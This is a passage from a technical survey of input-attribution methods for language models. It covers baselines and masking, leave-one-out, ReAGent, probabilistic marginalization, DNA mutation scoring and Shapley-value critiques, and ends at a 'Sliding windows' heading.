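They argue that the right choice depends on whether the purpose is to explain a particular model or to learn about the world. For a model of loan defaults, they replaced each applicant's highest-ranked features with their average values, one at a time. The predicted risk fell much faster with the independent ranking, which would make it more useful to a rejected applicant. In another experiment, they simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of 1,000 genes. The conditional ranking recovered more of the 40, because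 it spread credit to informative genes that the model did not use but that were correlated with genes it did use.

Attribution of generated text is normally meant to explain a particular model, which favors independent replacement. The main objection to independent replacement is that it creates inputs that never occur, such as "She moved to Hong table", and the model's behavior on them may mean little. But conditional replacement can restore the information it was meant to remove. Picard and colleagues describe a classifier that recognizes huskies by the snow behind them. A model that fills gaps realistically would replace the snow with more snow, so the snow would seem not to matter.

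The choice is still disputed, and *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) calls it "a source of controversy". *Causal Shapley Values* (2020) offers a third option, which depends on why two features are correlated. If they have a common cause, changing one doesn't change the other, and the result matches independent replacement. If they influence each other, it matches conditional replacement. For text, it is often simpler to treat words that frequently occur together, such as "Hong Kong", as one part.

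### A trained "absent" state

Ordinary autoregressive models learn to predict each token from the real tokens before it, so their training doesn't normally include gaps. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, argue that such a model therefore has no learned way to represent a missing word and extrapolates when given zeros or padding. A masked diffusion model instead trains on text in which a random share of the tokens, from none to all, is replaced with a mask token, and learns to recover the originals. Madsen and colleagues conclude that for these models the mask means "no information at this position".

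They built a model of this kind, Steerling-8B, and use the mask's embedding as the baseline for Integrated Gradients. They also masked words in the prompt during instruction tuning, so that masked prompts would remain in distribution. LLaDA, an earlier diffusion model, masks only the response at that stage.

The argument against zeros and padding seems right, but it doesn't apply to deletion, which can leave normal text. The argument for the mask is also incomplete, because Integrated Gradients follows a path through blends of the mask's embedding and the real word's, and the model was trained only on the two ends of that path. Swapping the word for a mask in one step would avoid the blends.

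Adding masks to an input can change a model's answer, which shouldn't happen if a mask carries no information. Piskorz, Pinneri and colleagues (2025) tested this on LLaDA-8B in *Masks Can Be Distracting*. The model had to infer a rule, such as "choose the adjective", from 10 relevant examples mixed with 40 irrelevant ones. The answer was a single token, marked by one mask, and they appended extra masks after it. Accuracy fell by up to 23 percentage points for the base version and 27 for the instruction-tuned one. Appending dots instead lowered accuracy by at most 3 and 10 points, respectively, so repetition alone doesn't explain the drop. Dream-7B, a diffusion model that started from the weights of an autoregressive one, lost 6 to 8 points with about 20 extra masks.

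Piskorz and colleagues largely removed the effect of extra masks on LLaDA by fine-tuning it to make the same predictions however many masks followed. Training on masked text therefore doesn't guarantee that masks are neutral, but fine-tuning can make them nearly so.

Sridhar and colleagues' results suggest the same for an autoregressive model. Fine-tuning Llama on text with about half the words ablated still left biases of 0.17 and 0.15 on two sets of medical questions, compared with less than 0.03 for image models retrained the same way. Another drawback of retraining is that the attributions then describe the retrained model, not the original.

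This is evidence against assuming that a mask is neutral just because the model was trained with it, but it doesn't settle whether masks are neutral in Steerling-8B. The extra masks for LLaDA were placed in the response rather than substituted for prompt words, and the two models also use masks and context differently. A direct test would be to mask irrelevant prompt words in Steerling-8B and check whether its outputs stay the same.

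### Comparing an edit with a paraphrase

Even a fluent replacement changes the wording along with the meaning, and wording alone can affect a language model's output. In *Compared to What?*, Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) changed the patient's gender in 919 medical questions, and DeepSeek-R1 changed its answer 14.9% of the time. When they only paraphrased a sentence of each question, the answer changed 14.1% of the time. The difference was not statistically significant, so the 14.9% rate does not show that the model is sensitive to gender.

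They therefore propose a control for every targeted edit. A language model paraphrases the original prompt, changing about the same fraction of its tokens as the targeted edit does, and a statistical test checks whether the targeted edit moves the outputs more than the paraphrase does. The fractions need to match because paraphrases that change more tokens can also change more answers. On one medical question, the share of changed answers rose from 6% to 14% as paraphrases went from changing 5% of the tokens to 60%.

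Yang and colleagues used this control to re-examine an earlier study that had reported effects of gender and writing style on medical advice. They ran 120 tests on 100 patient descriptions, combining four kinds of edit, three yes-or-no questions, two Llama models and five measures of change. Only five were significant, all for expressive language ("really", "very", exclamations) in the smaller model. Comparing the edits with the randomness of sampling would have been misleading, because 14 of the 24 combinations of edit, question and model showed an effect by that standard, but 12 of those 14 didn't hold up against paraphrases.

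The control can detect real effects. When the question was "Is this patient male?", swapping the gender changed 87% of the smaller model's answers and 96% of the larger one's, far more than paraphrasing did. The control also detected a subtle bias in Qwen3-32B when the model classified biographies as describing a professor or a nurse. Changing the person to a woman lowered the log-odds of "professor" by about half a unit, but it rarely changed the answer, only 0.7 percentage points more often than paraphrasing did. Measures based on probabilities were generally much better at finding small effects than counts of changed answers, which is another reason to rescore.

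A null result is weaker evidence than a positive one. The medical datasets were small, and a paraphrase may change the meaning a little, which would make the effect of an edit harder to detect. Yang and colleagues therefore describe the gender edits as indistinguishable from paraphrases, not as having no effect.

Their tests average over many prompts, but an analyst could run a similar check on a single attribution. In the film example, replacing "not" with "really" lowered the log-probability of "stayed" by 1.4 nats. If replacing "film" with "movie" lowered it by only 0.1 nats, the credit given to "not" would look reliable. If the drop were 1.2 nats, most of that credit could reflect a reaction to any change of wording.

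## How do substitution-based likelihood contrasts work?

In the film example, the credit for "not" came from comparing the probability of "stayed" when "not" was present with its probability when "not" was replaced. Every likelihood contrast makes this kind of comparison, and the methods differ in what they substitute for the original text. The simplest choice is to delete the text without substituting anything.

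### Removing one part at a time

Liu, Kandpal and Raffel (2024), in *AttriBoT*, define the leave-one-out attribution of passage i as

a(i) = log p(R | Q, C) − log p(R | Q, C without i)

Here Q is the question and C is the set of supplied passages. A positive attribution means that removing the passage makes the response less probable. The calculation takes one run for the full prompt and one for each passage.

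For the three passages of the first section, this gives A and B 0 nats each and C 2 nats. The passages that state the fact get nothing, and the passage that only adds a detail gets everything there is to get. If passage A had never been in the prompt, B's attribution would be 6:

| Prompt contains | A | B | C | Sum of attributions | Value of the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B and C | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 6 |
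| B and C | – | 6 | 2 | 8 | 6 |

The leave-one-out scores add up to less than the prompt's value in one row and more in the other, so they don't divide up a total. Each score measures what a part adds when all the others are present. B's zero means that the model doesn't need B when it has A, but the model could easily have used B anyway.

How often this matters depends on how often documents repeat facts. Yuan, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *One Fact, Many Places*, looked for repeated facts in a benchmark of questions about long PDF files. In one report, a chart on page 7 and the text beside it both give the share of voters who saw more mudslinging than in past elections, and another chart and sentence repeat it on page 34. The benchmark lists only the first chart as the source. In a test sample of 154 questions, 19.5% depended on a fact that the document also stated outside the listed source.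 The rate was higher for financial reports, at 14 of 26 questions in a larger pool.

Yuan and colleagues then gave four models six pages that always included a copy, and covered the listed source with a gray box (or a text marker, for the one model that read only text). Between 76% and 94% of the correct answers stayed correct. When they covered every copy they knew of, only 20% to 53% stayed correct. So for 41% to 56% of the correct answers, covering the listed source alone made no difference, even though the answer depended on the fact.

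These figures come from 25 to 32 questions per model, selected because they had copies, and the test counted only whether the answer was still correct. Leave-one-out on log-probabilities is more sensitive, since removing one of two copies may make an answer somewhat less probable without changing it. Copies may therefore hide each other's effects less completely than these figures suggest.

One remedy is to remove all the copies together, which requires finding them. An automatic search closed 78% of the gap between covering one source and covering all known copies in each of three models, though it missed many copies elsewhere in the documents. Removing the copies together shows whether the response depends on the fact, but as Yuan and colleagues point out, no combination of removals can show which copy the model read.

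Other material has less of this problem. On HotpotQA, a set of questions about Wikipedia paragraphs, Liu and colleagues found a correlation of 0.97 between the effect of removing a whole paragraph and the sum of its sentences' leave-one-out attributions. If sentences in the same paragraph had often duplicated each other, the sums would have been too low. The comparison did not test for copies in different paragraphs.

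### Replacing random groups of tokens

A method that sometimes removes both copies at once can give them credit. Zhao and Shan (2024), in *ReAGent*, do this with single tokens, and they swap in plausible words instead of deleting. Their method explains one generated token at a time, called the target here, as follows:

1. Give every token of the context a random starting score.
2. Pick 30% of the tokens at random and replace them with tokens predicted by RoBERTa, a smaller model trained to fill gaps in text.
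3. Measure Δp, the fall in the target's probability.
4. Add log((1 + Δp) / (1 − Δp)) to the score of every replaced token, and subtract the same amount from the score of every other token.
5. Replace the 70% of tokens with the lowest scores. If the target is still among the model's top three predictions, stop. Otherwise go back to step 2.

Zhao and Shan then apply a softmax to the scores and average the results of three runs.

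Suppose a prompt mentions arriving in Tennessee and ends with "I was staying in my favorite city,", and the model continues with "Nashville". One round replaces "Tennessee" and a few other tokens, and the probability of "Nashville" falls from 0.6 to 0.1. Δp is 0.5, so the update is log 3, or 1.1. The score of every replaced token rises by 1.1, and the score of every other token falls by 1.1. After the softmax, each replaced token is nine times as important relative to the others as it was before. A comma replaced in the same round gains as much as "Tennessee" does. But in later rounds the comma will often be replaced while "Tennessee" is not, and the probability will hardly fall, so "Tennessee" will end up with a higher score than the comma.

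With 30% of the tokens replaced, two tokens that duplicate each other are both replaced in about 9% of the rounds. Those rounds lower the target's probability and raise both tokens' scores, so duplicates no longer get zero. However, the final scores are shares of importance, not nats, and because they are all positive, they can't show that a token counted against the target. The updates also add up across rounds without being divided by the number of rounds, so a longer run tends to give a more lopsided result. Comparing the size of scores between two prompts is therefore unreliable.

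Zhao and Shan tested ReAGent against seven other methods on six GPT and OPT models with about 350 million to 6.7 billion parameters. Averaged over either tasks or models, ReAGent was the most faithful in 17 of 18 comparisons. When they replaced tokens with random ones from the vocabulary instead of RoBERTa's, the attributions improved for all six models on one of the two faithfulness measures, which measures how much the predictions change when high-scoring tokens are corrupted. This fits poorly with the usual argument for plausible replacements, though results on the other measure were mixed.

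Random tokens needed thousands of rounds, while RoBERTa's replacements needed a few hundred, and the longer runs may have raised the scores by making them more lopsided. Still, the results here support plausible replacements more for their speed than for their faithfulness.

### Averaging over every possible token

ReAGent tries a few replacements and needs a second model to suggest them. Shilpika, Graziani and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models*, replace a token with every token in the vocabulary and take all the probabilities from the model they are explaining. For token i of prompt X and response R, their score is

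A(i) = log [ p(R | X) / p(R | X with token i unknown) ]

"Unknown" means that the position is still there but could hold anything. The numerator is ordinary rescoring. The denominator is harder, because a language model gives the probability of what comes next and has no direct way to skip a position. But an unknown token must be some token, so the denominator is an average over the candidates v:

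p(R | X with token i unknown) = Σᵥ w(v) × p(R | X with v at position i)

The weight w(v) is the probability that v stands at position i, given the rest of the prompt on both sides. Bayes' rule expresses it in terms of forward predictions:

w(v) = p(v | left) × p(right | left, v) / Σᵤ p(u | left) × p(right | left, u)

"Left" and "right" are the parts of the prompt before and after position i. A candidate gets a high weight if it is likely after the left part and makes the right part likely. The analyst gets every term in both formulas by putting each candidate at position i, running the model on the prompt and response, and reading the probabilities.

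In an invented example, the prompt has the form "The soup was … hot, so I", the response is "waited", and the vocabulary allows only three words in the gap.

| Candidate | Probability after "The soup was" | Probability of "hot, so I" after it | Product | Weight | Probability of "waited" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "too" | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.06 | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| "very" | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.03 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| "not" | 0.4 | 0.025 | 0.01 | 0.1 | 0.05 |

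The products add up to 0.10, so dividing each by 0.10 gives the weights. The denominator of the score is 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.335. The score is log(0.5 / 0.335), or +0.40 nats, if the user wrote "too", and log(0.1 / 0.335), or −1.21 nats, if the user wrote "very". The negative score means "waited" is less probable after "very" than its weighted average across the candidate words. It does not mean "waited" would be more probable if the user had left out "very".

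Anyone implementing the method should use these formulas rather than the expanded version at the end of the paper. The paper's derivation is correct, but the expanded version multiplies by the left-hand probability twice, which would change the score of "too" from 0.40 to 1.60.

Kim, Yi and colleagues (2020) applied an earlier form of this idea to classifiers in *Interpretation of NLP models through input marginalization*. They averaged a classifier's output over replacements for a token, weighted by BERT's probabilities, and skipped candidates with a probability below 0.00001. Compared with replacing the token by zeros, averaging removed much of the credit given to uninformative words. On movie reviews, words that human annotators had tagged as neutral got an average attribution of 0.053 with averaging and 0.175 with zeros. Averaging also captured the softening effect of "bit" in a phrase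 like "a bit disappointing", where a reader might expect a stronger word such as "very". Shilpika and colleagues use the explained model's own predictions instead of BERT's.

They call the score parameter-free, and it does avoid settings such as ReAGent's 30%. But it still relies on a chosen baseline, conditional replacement, and that choice strongly affects which tokens can score at all.

### Predictable tokens can't score high

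The average in the denominator includes the real token x, with weight w(x). All the other terms are zero or positive, so

p(R | X with token i unknown) ≥ w(x) × p(R | X)

Dividing p(R | X) by both sides and taking logarithms gives

A(i) ≤ −log w(x)

A token's score can therefore never exceed minus the log of its own weight. For "too", with a weight of 0.6, the maximum is 0.51 nats. A token with a weight of 0.99 can't score above 0.01, however much the response depends on it. Scores have no matching lower limit, so a predictable token can still get a strongly negative score, though this should be rare when the model generated the response from the prompt being explained.

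The same limit appears if Bayes' rule is applied once more, which turns the score into

A(i) = log [ w(x, given the response as well) / w(x) ]

The score is thus the log of the factor by which the response multiplies the token's probability. In the soup example, seeing "waited" raises the weight of "too" from 0.60 to about 0.90, and log(0.90 / 0.60) is again 0.40. If a token was almost certain beforehand, its score can't be much above zero.

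The method underrates pieces of words most. In "Krusty", "usty" is easy to guess after "Kr", and "Kr" is easy to guess before "usty", so both should score close to zero even if the word decides the answer. If a prompt states the moon's diameter twice, each figure is predictable from the other, so neither can score much. Leave-one-out has the same problem with duplicates, but this method can also miss tokens that leave-one-out catches. Deleting "Kong" from "Hong Kong" may well change a response, while treating it as unknown changes almost nothing.

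The score is a sound measure of the information a token adds beyond what the model can predict from the rest of the prompt, but it is biased against predictable tokens when used to measure which tokens the response relies on. Treating a whole word as one unit would help with word fragments, but the exact average would then run over every combination of replacement tokens. Kim and colleagues' formula for two tokens has some 900 million terms with BERT's vocabulary of about 30,000.

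### Experiments on eight small models

Shilpika and colleagues computed the score for seven prompts and eight models with 137 million to 1.7 billion parameters, including GPT-2, GPT-Neo, Llama 3.2 and Qwen3. The prompts were short stories to continue and simple questions, one of them misleading ("What year did Albert Einstein visit Mars?"). For each prompt, they explained one greedy response and the most frequent of 500 sampled responses.

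The effect of the ceiling shows in their results, although they don't derive it. Two prompts label their contents with "Passage" or "Sentence" and then "Question". "Question", a single token, scored high. "Passage", which the models split into "Pass" and "age", scored lower. "Sentence" scored high except in GPT-Neo, the only model that split it. The models may well have relied on "Passage" less, but splitting the word would lower its score anyway.

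In Llama, the token "age" even had a negative score. The prompt asked when the Cassini probe was launched, and Llama's response began with "1997?" and drifted into remarks about grammar. Given that response, "entence" scored higher than "age". When Shilpika and colleagues changed "Passage" to "Sentence" (and in another run to the nonsense word "Passentence"), Llama answered "The answer is 1997." They present this as a way to find and fix the causes of poor output. The fix worked, but the score doesn't explain why. A negative score means that other tokens would have made the *original*, muddled response more probable, which is no reason to expect a better response.

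A separate check provides stronger evidence for the score. The researchers replaced each prompt token with its most probable alternatives, enough to cover 90% of the probability, and had the model write new responses. Replacing tokens with large positive or negative scores led to more varied responses and fewer exact copies of the original. This held even when those tokens had few alternatives, so the number of replacements doesn't fully explain the result.

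They also compared the score with five other methods (two based on gradients, plus LIME, occlusion and ReAGent) on four measures of faithfulness. They report that it did better than the others or came close in most cases. This is modest evidence, because seven prompts are too few to separate methods that score similarly, and at least one of the measures removes tokens by replacing them, which may favor a method that also replaces tokens. The comparison left out the two OLMo models, which the software for the other methods didn't support, and ReAGent didn't run on Llama. All eight models are tiny by current standards, and trying every token in the vocabulary takes so much computation that the method is difficult to run on larger ones.

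### Entropy as a sign of good training

The weights w(v) are informative in themselves. Their entropy,

S = −Σᵥ w(v) × log w(v),

is zero when one candidate has all the weight and largest when all candidates are equally likely. Shilpika and colleagues compute it twice for each token, first from the prompt alone and then with the response included. In the soup example, the response lowers it from 0.90 to 0.38 nats, because "waited" makes "too" the clear favorite.

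Across the models Shilpika and colleagues tested, tokens with scores near zero mostly had low entropy, but in GPT-2 and GPT-Neo those tokens had higher entropy. They interpret this as a sign of training convergence, meaning how closely a model matches the distribution of its training text. They argue that in a well-trained model, a token with no effect on the response should be one that the context already implies. Tokens that are both irrelevant and hard to guess are noise, which should be rare in a reasonable prompt.

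The first half of the pattern is weak evidence because any model would show it. When the entropy is low and the real token has most of the probability, the score can't rise much above zero, even if the model is badly trained and confident for bad reasons.

Tokens that combine a near-zero score with high entropy are more informative, because the arithmetic doesn't guarantee that they occur. But good models should produce them too. One of the prompts describes a hiker who packs "a warm jacket" and later, on the mountaintop, feels "a sense of". The jacket could just as well be light or waterproof, and the word after "a sense of" would probably be the same. A good model of English should therefore spread its probability over several adjectives where "warm" appears. Some entropy at such a token is expected because several words fit, and only the excess could reflect poor training.

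GPT-2 and GPT-Neo may fit their training text less well than the newer models. If so, they would probably have higher entropy at tokens of every kind, and their average log-probability on ordinary text would show the poorer fit more directly. The eight models also differ in size, training data and instruction tuning, any of which could affect the entropies. A better test would check whether the pattern appears as one model's predictions improve during training. Shilpika and colleagues leave that to future work.

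The entropies are more useful for finding oddities that the score doesn't show. In Llama, the question mark in "When was the Cassini launched?" had a score near zero. Yet adding the response changed the probabilities at that position far more than at any other near-zero token, and made "in" the most likely token, as in "launched in 1997?". The score doesn't reflect this because it tracks only the token the user wrote, whose probability barely changed.

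### Scoring mutations in DNA and proteins

Biologists use the same arithmetic for a different purpose. Evo 2 is a language model trained on DNA, whose tokens are the four letters of the genetic code. To judge a mutation, an analyst compares the probability of the sequence with and without it. In ToolUniverse, a library of scientific software, the tool for Evo 2 computes

score = log p(mutated sequence) − log p(reference sequence)

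A negative score means that the model assigns the mutated sequence a lower likelihood than the original, which suggests that the mutation may be harmful. NVIDIA's *Zero-shot prediction of BRCA1 variant effects with Evo 2* applies this score to BRCA1, a DNA-repair gene in which some mutations raise the risk of breast and ovarian cancer.

Mutation scoring involves no response, because the model scores the sequence itself. The chain rule splits the sequence's probability into the part before the mutation, the letter itself and the part after it. The part before the mutation cancels when the original and mutated sequences are compared, leaving log w(new letter) − log w(old letter), with the same weights as in the attribution score. If the soup prompt were the sequence, changing "too" to "very" would score log(0.3 / 0.6), or −0.69. The weights that the attribution score uses as background for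 judging a response are themselves the result in mutation scoring.

Many protein models learn by filling in masked positions, so they give these weights directly. The standard score, used by the recAMPLIFY family of protein models (*recAMPLIFY*, 2026), is the log-probability of the mutant amino acid minus that of the original, with the position masked. For several mutations, the score is the sum of these differences. The usual benchmark, ProteinGym, compares such scores with 217 sets of laboratory measurements covering about 2.5 million variants. Adding up the differences ignores interactions between mutations, much as leave-one-out ignores interactions between passages.

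Mutation scores can be checked against laboratory and clinical data, an outside standard that attributions for text lack. This checks whether the model is right about biology, so a score can describe the model perfectly and still fail. *Genome modelling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2* (2026) reports accurate predictions of mutation effects, including for BRCA1, without training on the task. *Beyond the Black Box* tested Evo 2 on ACVRL1, a gene linked to a hereditary disorder of the blood vessels, by measuring the chance that a harmful variant ranks as more disruptive than a harmless one. Guessing would score 0.5. Evo 2 reached 0.797 on 309 variants, but only 13 of those were in the harmless group, so the figure is uncertain. On 39 variants that other tools had also scored, it reached 0.708, compared with 0.935 for AlphaMissense, a specialized predictor.

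The starting sequence also matters. *Evaluating DNA function understanding in genomic language models using evolutionarily implausible sequences* (2025) tested 12 models on mutations that disable gene expression, using five sets of sequences. Accuracy fell sharply when the model assigned the original sequence a low probability. A mutation that breaks a natural gene changes the score by making the gene look less natural, but an artificial sequence already looks unnatural, so a further change may barely affect its score.

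## How do Shapley values divide the credit?

Leave-one-out gives passages A and B no credit because it removes each one only while the other is still in the prompt. A Shapley value instead averages what a passage contributes over every possible order of adding the passages to an empty prompt. A comes before B in half of those orders, and in that half A supplies the fact.

Three passages have six possible orders. The table shows how many nats each passage adds when its turn comes.

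| Order | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| A, C, B | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| B, A, C | 0 | 4 | 2 |
| B, C, A | 0 | 4 | 2 |
| C, A, B | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| C, B, A | 0 | 6 | 0 |
| Average | 7/3 | 7/3 | 4/3 |

The averages add up to 6 nats, the value of the full prompt. C adds nothing when it comes first, because the model can't use the detail without the fact. Whichever passage then supplies the fact gets credit for both the fact and the detail.

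An equivalent formula groups the orders by which parts come before part i. For n parts,

φ(i) = Σ_S [ |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S with i) − v(S) ]

The sum runs over every set S of parts that leaves out i, and |S| is the number of parts in S. The first bracket is the share of all orders in which exactly the parts in S come before i. The second is what i adds to them. For passage A, the possible sets are the empty one, B alone, C alone, and B with C:

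φ(A) = 1/3 × 4 + 1/6 × 0 + 1/6 × 6 + 1/3 × 0 = 7/3

### Four axioms

The game theorist Lloyd Shapley proved in 1953 that only this formula satisfies four conditions, or axioms:

- Efficiency: the attributions add up to the value of the full prompt minus the value of the empty one.
- Symmetry: two parts that always add the same amount get the same attribution.
- Null player: a part that never adds anything gets zero.
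- Linearity: if one value function is the sum of two others, its attributions are the sums of theirs.

Leave-one-out satisfies all of these except efficiency.

### Sampling the orders

Calculating Shapley values exactly requires running the model on every subset of the parts, which takes 8 runs for 3 passages and more than a million for 20. *Sampling Permutations for Shapley Value Estimation* (Mitchell, Cooper and colleagues, 2021) describes the usual way to estimate them, first used in 1960 to study voting in the US electoral college. The analyst puts the parts in a random order and adds them to an empty prompt one at a time, running the model on the empty prompt and again after each addition. One order of 20 passages takes 21 runs and gives one contribution for each passage. Averaging each passage's contributions over many random orders gives its estimated Shapley value.

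The estimate is correct on average, and its typical error shrinks with the square root of the number of orders, so halving the error takes four times as many orders. In the example, A's contributions vary between orders with a standard deviation of 2.4 nats, so an estimate from 100 random orders would typically be off by about 0.24 nats. For 20 passages, 100 orders would take 2,100 runs.

Efficiency holds even for a single order, because every row of the table adds up to 6. A correct total is therefore not evidence that the sample was large enough.

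The number of subsets doubles with each extra part. *The Query Channel* (2026) points out that splitting a text into smaller tokens may therefore make token-level attributions harder to recover from a fixed number of runs. KernelSHAP, covered in the next section, estimates Shapley values by regression.

### Are the axioms what an explanation needs?

Shapley's proof doesn't show that the axioms suit explanations, and Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020), in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*, argue that they often don't. They question linearity, among other things, because they see little meaning in the sum of two games. Without linearity, the other axioms would allow an analyst to give null players nothing and split the credit equally among the rest, which would give each of the three passages 2 nats.

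The log-probability of a generated response is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens. By linearity, a passage's attribution for the whole response therefore equals the sum of its attributions for the individual tokens. This wouldn't work with plain probabilities, because they multiply.

Another of their examples is a model that multiplies its inputs together. If the inputs are independent and average zero, each gets an equal share of the output, even if one is 10 and another is 0.2. This objection seems weaker for passages, which are either present or absent. If a response needs three passages, and any two are useless without the other, it is reasonable to give each a third of the credit.

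Their objection about duplicates is harder to dismiss. If the prompt contained only B and C, B would get 5 nats and C would get 1. Adding A, which repeats B's fact, doesn't change the probability of the response, but it raises C's attribution from 1 to 4/3. With nine copies of the fact, C would get 1.8. If the analyst treated A and B as one part, the pair would get 5 and C would get 1 again. The attributions depend on how the analyst divides the text. Kumar and colleagues make this argument about a duplicated feature in a data set, and warn that two fairness audits of effectively the same model could disagree for this reason. One remedy they discuss is to average only over orders that put causes before their effects, but the analyst must then know which parts are causes.

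They also object that people explain events selectively and prefer causes that were necessary. Suppose a beetle grows long wings if the temperature is right and it has either of two mutations. For a beetle with both mutations, people would tend to cite the temperature, because neither mutation was needed. Shapley values give the temperature two thirds of the credit and each mutation a sixth, while leave-one-out gives the temperature all of it. Leave-one-out is more useful here for finding what the outcome depended on, while Shapley values are more useful for finding everything that could have helped bring it about.

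*Feature Importance* (2023) raises the question of what a Shapley value of 7.2 means. The 7/3 nats for passage A are also hard to interpret, because A adds 0, 4 or 6 nats depending on what is already in the prompt, and never 7/3. The paper also questions why the axioms should refer to every possible submodel. For a prompt with 20 passages, half the weight in each passage's attribution falls on prompts that contain nine or fewer of the other 19. How the model handles those prompts may have little to do with how it handled all 20.

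A part can also get credit from small subsets even if it made no difference in the actual prompt. Suppose passage D misleads the model only when A is missing. Alone, A is worth 4 nats and D is worth −2, and together they are worth 4. D's Shapley value is −1, although removing it from the full prompt changes nothing. *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) proves the stronger result that, for functions with yes-or-no inputs, an irrelevant input can rank above a relevant one. It defines an irrelevant input as one that appears in no irreducible rule that explains the prediction. Such a ranking is misleading to readers who share that definition, but may not be to those who also want to know what the model would do with less information.

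Sundararajan and Najmi (2019), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, argue that the uniqueness result is meaningless because different value functions give very different attributions for the same model. The axioms may also hold for the value function but not for the model. With conditional replacement, for example, an input that the model ignores can still get credit, as "Hong" did in "Hong Kong". Sundararajan and Najmi prefer to replace absent inputs with fixed baseline values, and they give a separate uniqueness result for this version.

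Chen and colleagues reply to Kumar and colleagues that independent and conditional replacement serve different purposes and are not evidence of a flaw in Shapley values. Another reply, *Threading the Needle of On and Off-Manifold Value Functions for Shapley Explanations* (2022), places axioms on the value function itself and derives from them a single value function that accounts for both the model's output and how common each input is in the data. An analyst who rejects those axioms can still choose a different value function.

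Chen and Guo (2026), in *Shapley in Context*, defend the fixed-baseline version for financial text. They add axioms based on knowledge of the field, such as that a word which doesn't lower the score in any context must not get a negative attribution. In one of their examples, a financial sentiment model called FinBERT scores "strong earnings for this quarter" at 0.94 on a scale from −1 to 1, and a neutral baseline sentence at −0.04. The difference of 0.98 divides sensibly into 0.95 for "strong", 0.05 for "earnings" and −0.02 for "for this quarter". But the axiom is no reason to prefer Shapley values, because leave-one-out uses one of the contributions that the Shapley value averages and so satisfies the axiom too.

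### What each value function measures

*Local Additive Feature Attribution* says the value function is often the most consequential choice in Shapley-based attribution. The choice is especially open for generated text, because a response isn't a number. *Inflation Attitudes of Large Language Models* (2025) avoids this problem by having the model answer only with a numerical estimate of inflation. Rescoring also gives a single number, but only for one exact wording of the response.

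The parts can be of any kind. *Do VLMs Answer Without Looking?* (2026) divides credit between the pieces of a question and the pieces of an image. *Quantifying Retriever-Generator Alignment in RAG with Local Explanations* (2026) computes a Shapley value for every retrieved document and generated token, which is feasible only when there are few documents. It notes that documents retrieved for the same question tend to overlap, so duplicates like A and B are likely to be common.

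*TokenSHAP*, which compares regenerated answers with the original by their word counts, doesn't quite compute Shapley values. For each token, it takes the average similarity of the tested subsets that contain the token and subtracts the average for those that don't, without the weights in the Shapley formula. If it tested every subset, the result would be the Banzhaf value, a related measure from game theory. For the three passages, this calculation gives 2.5, 2.5 and 1.5 nats, which add up to 6.5 instead of 6. The gap can be larger in long prompts. Nearly all random subsets of a 40-token prompt contain between 10 and 30 tokens, whereas Shapley values give every subset size the same total weight.

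The evidence for TokenSHAP is thin. Horovicz and Goldshmidt, who developed it, inserted random words into prompts and checked whether these scored lower than the real words. The average gap was 0.033 with TokenSHAP, 0.019 when the model Llama 3 rated the words itself, and 0.017 with random scores. Random scores should produce no gap on average, so chance alone produced a gap about half as large as TokenSHAP's. In a second test, adding random subsets to the leave-one-out runs clearly improved the estimates only once the method sampled at least 40% of all subsets, which for a 20-token prompt would mean generating about 419,000 responses.

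*TokenShapley* (Xiao, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) defines a different game, in which the players are the tokens of the supplied documents. The method stores each token with a hidden state, a list of numbers that represents the words before it in its sentence. To explain a token of the response, it computes the hidden state for the question and the response so far, then finds the most similar stored ones. Each token stored with those states counts as a vote for the next token. The experiments count only the vote of the nearest one, so a set of document tokens has a value of 1 if the member with the most similar hidden state is the same word as the response token, and 0 otherwise.

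Suppose the response token is "1997" and the three nearest tokens in the documents are, from closest to farthest, "1997", "2004" and another "1997". Their Shapley values are 5/6, −1/6 and 1/3. The farther "1997" gets credit only in orders where it is added first. The "2004" loses credit in the one order where it displaces the farther "1997" before the closer one is added. This game is simple enough to solve exactly, without sampling. Xiao and colleagues then use linearity to add up the attributions over phrases and sentences.

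TokenShapley's value function measures whether similar wording in the documents leads to the same next word, which is good evidence of copying. But it can't detect whether the response would change without a document, because TokenShapley never runs the model on a shortened prompt. Also, only tokens identical to the response token can get positive credit, so a passage that mentions "two dozen" eggs gets none for a "24" in the response.

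*MaxShapley* (2025) aims to share credit fairly among the sources of a search engine's generated answer. It breaks the answer into key points and scores how well each source supports each point, so its attributions are corroborative rather than contributive. The value of a set of sources is a weighted sum of the best support for each point. If one source supports a point at 0.9 and another at 0.6, they get 0.6 and 0.3 respectively. *Prompt Valuation Based on Shapley Values* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2023) values a set of prompts by the accuracy it produces on test questions. Its attributions therefore show how useful a prompt is for a task, but can't explain a single output.

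### When the same prompt gives different responses

Naudot and colleagues also regenerate the response in llmSHAP, but they compare it with the original using embeddings of the whole text. A paraphrase therefore lowers the similarity score less than it does with word counts.

As with any method that samples new responses, the attributions may then add up to the wrong total. A prompt with two parts shows the size of the error:

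φ(a) = ½ [v(a) − v(∅)] + ½ [v(a, b) − v(b)]

φ(b) = ½ [v(b) − v(∅)] + ½ [v(a, b) − v(a)]

When the two lines are added, v(a) cancels only if both lines use the same value for it. Suppose each line uses a separate run of the model on the prompt containing only part a, and the similarities are 0.8 and 0.6. The total is then off by half the difference, or 0.1, so efficiency fails.

These errors average out to zero over many repetitions, so efficiency fails in a given run but holds on average. *Shapley Values with Uncertain Value Functions* (Heese, Mücke and colleagues, 2023) proves more generally that the expected attributions under a noisy value function are the Shapley values of some noise-free value function, so they satisfy all four axioms. If the noise has the same average for every subset, the expected attributions equal the attributions without noise.

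Caching, or reusing one stored response for each partial prompt, restores the exact total. Naudot and colleagues warn that it may also make the model seem less random than it is. The axioms then hold for the stored responses, but not necessarily for the model's response probabilities. Suppose the word "please" has no effect on how likely any response is. The stored responses with and without it are still separate random draws, so they will usually differ, and the word will probably get some credit or blame. Rescoring a fixed response avoids this problem.

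### Sliding windows

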